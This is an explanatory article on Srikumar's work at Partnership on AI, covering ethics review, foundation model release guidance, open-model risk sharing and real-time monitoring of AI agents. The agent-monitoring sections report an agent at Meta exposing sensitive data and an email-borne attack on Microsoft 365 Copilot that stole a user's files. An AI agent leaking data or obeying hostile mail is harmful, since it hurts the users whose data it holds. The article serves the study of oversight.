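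By then, some conferences had tried what PAI recommended. NeurIPS required a statement of broader impact with every paper in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist in 2021. In *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022) cited a survey, co-written by Abuhamad, in which most researchers had spent less than two hours on the 2020 statement. Other studies found that the statements varied widely in quality and that authors preferred to discuss benefits. Writing a short statement just before the deadline is unlikely to lead researchers to change their work.

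Srikumar and colleagues therefore called for evidence before the field settled on one method. They proposed studying how ethics review affects researchers, trying it in more parts of AI, and holding regular meetings where organizers and outside experts could compare results. They noted that NeurIPS, which mostly covers methods and theory, had started ethics review before the leading computer vision conferences, whose research is closer to practical use. They cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, as a model for the meetings.

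They also suggested that conferences could start with voluntary reviews, so that authors could learn without a reason to game the process. Voluntary reviews would probably be more honest but harder to evaluate, because the researchers who volunteer are likely to be those who already think about harm. A conference could avoid this problem by assigning the review to a random group of authors, but would then lose the advantages of a voluntary system.

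The white paper directly influenced at least one journal. In 2021, Nature Machine Intelligence cited it when announcing that it would ask for an ethical statement in papers that involve identifying people or using related sensitive data. The policy was narrower than PAI's recommendation, which applied to all AI research. The journal already had a connection to the white paper, since PAI had thanked Liesbeth Venema, of the journal, for her contributions.

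## How did her role at Partnership on AI grow, and what has she led there?

Srikumar's early work at Partnership on AI (PAI) was about how researchers publish AI research. She later led its guidance on how companies release foundation models and monitor AI agents. The shift began in December 2021, when PAI announced her wider duties as Program Lead for Safety-Critical AI, with a focus on publication norms and "a forthcoming workstream on safety norms for AI products". This workstream probably became the foundation model guidance, since the program's steering committee began meeting about that guidance in 2022.

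In the same announcement, PAI named Christine Custis Head of Fairness, Accountability, Safety, and Transparency, a new group that included Safety-Critical AI. Custis already ran PAI's work on fairness and on ABOUT ML, a project about documenting machine learning systems, and was now to coordinate all three areas. Srikumar did not yet head AI safety at PAI, and Custis was probably her superior.

The program had its shorter name by 24 October 2023, when a press release from Partnership on AI (2023) called Srikumar "Lead for AI Safety". The committee that advised her still had the old name. A copy of her CSER profile from February 2025 lists her as Head of the AI Safety Program, so she probably got that title between those two dates. She may have run the program for some time before getting it, since Custis is missing from Partnership on AI's later staff list, where the most senior person in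 the labor program is also called "Lead".

### The 2023 guidance on foundation models

PAI wrote the guidance for "model providers", the organizations that train foundation models. PAI first called it the Shared Protocols, according to its *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023). IBM co-hosted a workshop in April 2023, and a working group developed the text over the summer. On the guidance's website, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, PAI credits Srikumar with leading the effort and counts more than 40 participating institutions.

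Eight of the working group's 15 members came from Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five came from research and policy organizations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The other two were Srikumar and her PAI colleague Kasia Chmielinski. PAI released the draft in London, eight days before Britain's AI Safety Summit, and took public comments until 15 January 2024.

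Developers using the website first choose one of three capability levels. The lowest is for models with a narrow purpose and little potential for harm, such as music generators. The middle level covers chatbots, image generators, voice cloning and some scientific models, and PAI put GPT-4 there. The highest is for "frontier" models, which go well beyond the current state of the art. Signs of a frontier model include a big jump in computing power, evidence that the model can teach itself, and the ability to act directly in the world. A developer who is unsure should choose the higher level.

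The developer then chooses a type of release. Under open access, anyone can get the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Under restricted access, people use the model through an interface that the company controls. The other options are closed development, where only staff and a few outside testers have access, and a research release, which demonstrates an idea and is not a finished product. PAI then shows a checklist for that combination, drawn from its 22 guidelines. Each guideline has "baseline" practices, the suggested minimum, and many have "recommended" practices that go further.

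All 22 apply to a frontier model with restricted access. Before research begins, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do and writes a "pre-systems card" describing the planned training data, tests and safety work. Ideally, the developer also writes a "safety case" explaining why the model is safe enough to develop. Before release, it gives outside researchers enough access, time and computing power to test the model properly. After release, it watches for misuse, reports critical incidents to regulators, and has criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model.

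The guidelines also cover environmental effects, severe risks to jobs, and paying data labelers above the local living wage. At the launch, Srikumar said the guidance "bridges different outlooks on risks" among AI scientists and ethicists.

Some of the requirements are easy to avoid. Developers submit the pre-systems card to regulators only "where required", and can omit details from their public reports when sharing them "carries sufficient risk of harm". PAI does not say who judges that risk, so in practice the company does. The 2021 white paper on publication had the same weakness.

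### What happens if a company wants to release a frontier model openly?

A company that has trained a model far more capable than any other may want to publish its weights. If it selects "frontier" and "open access" on PAI's website, it gets no checklist, only advice to start with a staged rollout and restricted access, because such a model may have abilities that nobody has tested enough in use. The company would follow the 22 guidelines, release the model to a limited group, and fix the problems it found. Open release might become acceptable later "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated".

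PAI is more cautious about open releases because nobody can undo them. If people misuse a restricted model, the company can block them or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, train it further to remove its safety features, and run it unmonitored on their own hardware.

In December 2023, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) described PAI as recommending against open release of the most capable models, while HAI's own brief argued that policy should support open models. The positions are closer than they sound because PAI's advice covers only the most capable models and is meant to be temporary. But PAI did not define "adequate safeguards", so a company could claim to have met that condition at almost any time, and critics could always dispute the claim.

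The definition of "frontier" also shifts over time. A model that PAI would have wanted restricted in 2023 drops to the middle level once competitors catch up, and its developer can then use the open access checklist even though the model is just as capable as before. This makes sense if the danger depends on what a model adds to those already available, but much less sense for dangers such as help with building a bioweapon. The criterion about acting in the world has the opposite problem, because it would count many fairly ordinary AI agents as frontier models.

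### Who is responsible for an open model?

People who commented publicly on the draft asked for more about open models and about companies other than the original developer. PAI and GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform, held a workshop on both subjects on 11 April 2024. The resulting report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), came out that July. Jiyoo Chang had been a research fellow at PAI when Srikumar arrived.

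They used "value chain" to mean everyone involved in getting a model from its training data to its users. Their example was fake intimate images of real people, which several organizations in the chain can help prevent.

| Actor | Examples | What it can do about fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Meta, Mistral | Screen the training data and add content filters |
| Model adapters, who train an existing model further | Databricks, Scale AI | Add content filters to the adapted model |
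| Hosting services | Hugging Face, Civitai | Enforce their rules against models made to produce such images |
| Application developers | Midjourney | Detect the images and let users report them |
| Distribution platforms | Facebook, YouTube | Limit how far the images spread |

Srikumar and colleagues listed 15 measures and marked which of the first four groups should take the lead on each. Ten aim to prevent harm, two to detect it, and three to respond to it. The chain also includes companies that supply chips and cloud computing, such as Nvidia and Amazon's AWS, but the summary of who should do what leaves them out. This gap is notable because a cloud company can cut off a customer, which the original developer of an open model usually can't do.

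They acknowledged that some of the measures are weak. A developer can publish a license that bans harmful uses, but usually only the rights holder can enforce it, and strict terms may push users towards less careful developers. A user who runs an open language model at home can skip the watermarking step. A hosting service could review models before people upload them, but it might then legally count as a publisher.

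They also distinguished deliberate misuse from reckless use by people who don't understand the model. Better documentation would help a careless startup but would not stop a fraudster. For misuse, they suggested measures outside AI, such as tighter security at biology labs.

Their comparison with encrypted messaging is less convincing. They noted that messaging companies can often fight abuse without reading anyone's messages, and hoped that open models could likewise become safer without losing their openness. But a messaging company still runs its service and can act on reports from users, while the developer of an open model may have no contact with the person running it.

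The report also acknowledged that nobody had yet defined how much risk should rule out open release. It repeated PAI's advice to restrict frontier models at first.

Partnership on AI (PAI) published the expanded version of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) in November, after planning the update for that spring. It consists of three checklists: one for frontier models with restricted access, one for frontier models that a company uses only inside its own products, and one for advanced models released openly. None covers frontier models released openly. The open-release checklist changed most because it now divides the work among developers, adapters, hosting services and application developers, largely as the July report had proposed. The new version also mentions AI agents in its definition of foundation models.

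### Detecting failures in AI agents

In September 2025, Srikumar and 12 co-authors published Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which called for automated systems that watch an agent as it works, flag unusual behavior, and either stop the agent or alert a person. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may have already acted on its mistake, for example by sending money.

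They argued that the amount of monitoring should depend on the stakes of the agent's actions, how reversible they are, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design lets it do. The stakes are low for an agent that schedules meetings, although it can't take back an invitation it has sent. An agent that pays a company's suppliers handles sensitive financial data and makes transfers that may be impossible to reverse. If it also remembers earlier sessions and chooses its own tools, one mistake can affect many later steps. Such an agent would need checks before it acts, while it acts, and across the whole task. They also looked at other safety-critical industries and found that detecting failures there can reduce harm.

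Srikumar's name comes first, then two PAI colleagues, then ten outside authors in alphabetical order, so she probably led the project. The outside authors included staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sell agents. In Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change*, Finlay wrote that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had given seed funding for the monitoring work, and that PAI was forming a new AI Safety Steering Committee to continue it. Mia Hoffmann, a researcher at the center, was also an author.

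The report warned that monitoring could cost about as much as running the agents. In July 2026, Srikumar and Vinh X. Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that regulators and safety experts were assuming companies had monitoring systems that did not yet exist in mature form. The need for monitoring was growing quickly. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or moving money, rose from 27% to 65%. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

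They described a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. If the bank recorded every step, storing and processing the records would be impractically expensive, and some of the data would sit with other companies. Using AI to check the agents in real time also adds cost, and Anthropic had found that one such system added more than 20% to the cost of running a model. A person with expertise also has to review the alerts and decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or discriminated against a client.

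Srikumar and Nguyen therefore told companies to monitor risky agents heavily and others lightly. Anthropic had cut the extra computing its checks required from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first flagged. Srikumar and Nguyen also wanted a shared format for agents' records, with built-in privacy protections, but thought companies should not wait for it.

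They considered the objection that companies should limit what agents can do instead of watching them do it. They replied that limits alone work only for failures you can predict, and that monitoring is for the ones you can't. This is only partly right, because an agent with no access to payments can't lose money by making a transfer, however unexpectedly it fails. Their own proposal also depends on prediction, since a company has to decide in advance which agents are risky. One of their examples was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal a user's files by sending an email. A company could easily have classed an office assistant as low-risk. The two approaches work best together, with limits to prevent the worst outcomes and monitoring for the rest.

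### Has anyone used the guidance?

There is little evidence that PAI's guidance has influenced practice or policy. The OECD lists *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which makes the guidance easier to find but doesn't show that anyone follows it. PAI also wanted to inform the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page lists a November 2024 article on what the EU could learn from its work, but that doesn't show whether the code's drafters took its advice.

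Praise from companies is also weak evidence. Joelle Pineau, then at Meta, called the 2023 draft one of the most comprehensive frameworks for open release, but she was also vice-chair of PAI's board. None of the supporters PAI quoted at the launch committed their organization to following the guidance. GitHub said in *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) that the July report would help policymakers, who often understand open models less well than closed ones. GitHub was not a neutral judge either, since it had co-hosted the workshop and hosts about 1.6 million repositories of AI components.

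In the 2023 draft, Partnership on AI promised a group that would apply the guidance and report on examples each year. The website still described this as a future step after its July 2024 update.

Real-time monitoring has much wider support. By July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen could cite the International AI Safety Report and Google DeepMind's plan for monitoring its own agents. But PAI may not have influenced either one.

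The broader criticism is that companies should not help write the rules for their own products, especially rules they are free to ignore. In September 2026, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, called for a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job", as quoted on the institute's *Related Press* page. She was talking about government regulation in general, not PAI, and PAI lists her institute as a partner. Still, the criticism fits guidance from a working group in which companies outnumbered outside organizations.

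PAI answers that the guidance complements regulation and is "not intended to replace" it. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, a member of the steering committee, said updated regulation was urgently needed for the harms that automated systems already cause. But she saw a use for the guidance where a model had no particular application yet and so did not clearly fall under existing rules. Srikumar argued at the launch that AI needed "adaptable, consensus-based frameworks" because companies were releasing models in so many ways.

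This is a reasonable defense of having voluntary guidance, but it doesn't settle whether companies weakened the text. The evidence on that is mixed. The advice against releasing frontier models openly was inconvenient for Meta, which was known for its open models and had a representative in the working group, but the exceptions for sensitive information suit every developer.

### Computing power and poorer countries

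Srikumar researches binding rules at Cambridge, where she is a research affiliate of CSER. She works with its AI: Futures and Responsibility team on proposals to regulate computing power to reduce existential risk. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which governments can track much more easily than software or ideas. The EU's AI Act already uses computing power as a threshold, and Stanford HAI noted in its brief that the act seemed to exempt open models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

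She asks whether such rules would make access less fair for the "majority world", the countries outside the rich minority, most of which have few of these chips. If governments let only approved organizations use very large amounts of computing power, the companies and countries that already have it could keep their lead. A poorer country might then depend on foreign companies for the most capable models and have to accept their prices and rules.

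The severity of this conflict depends on where the limit is set. A high limit would affect only the few organizations training the largest models, and poorer countries could still train smaller ones and run models made elsewhere. A low limit, or one that also covered running models, would restrict them much more. Open models could reduce the effect, because a country can adapt one without paying to train it from scratch, but PAI itself advises holding back the most capable open models at first. Her CSER profile includes the question but no answer.
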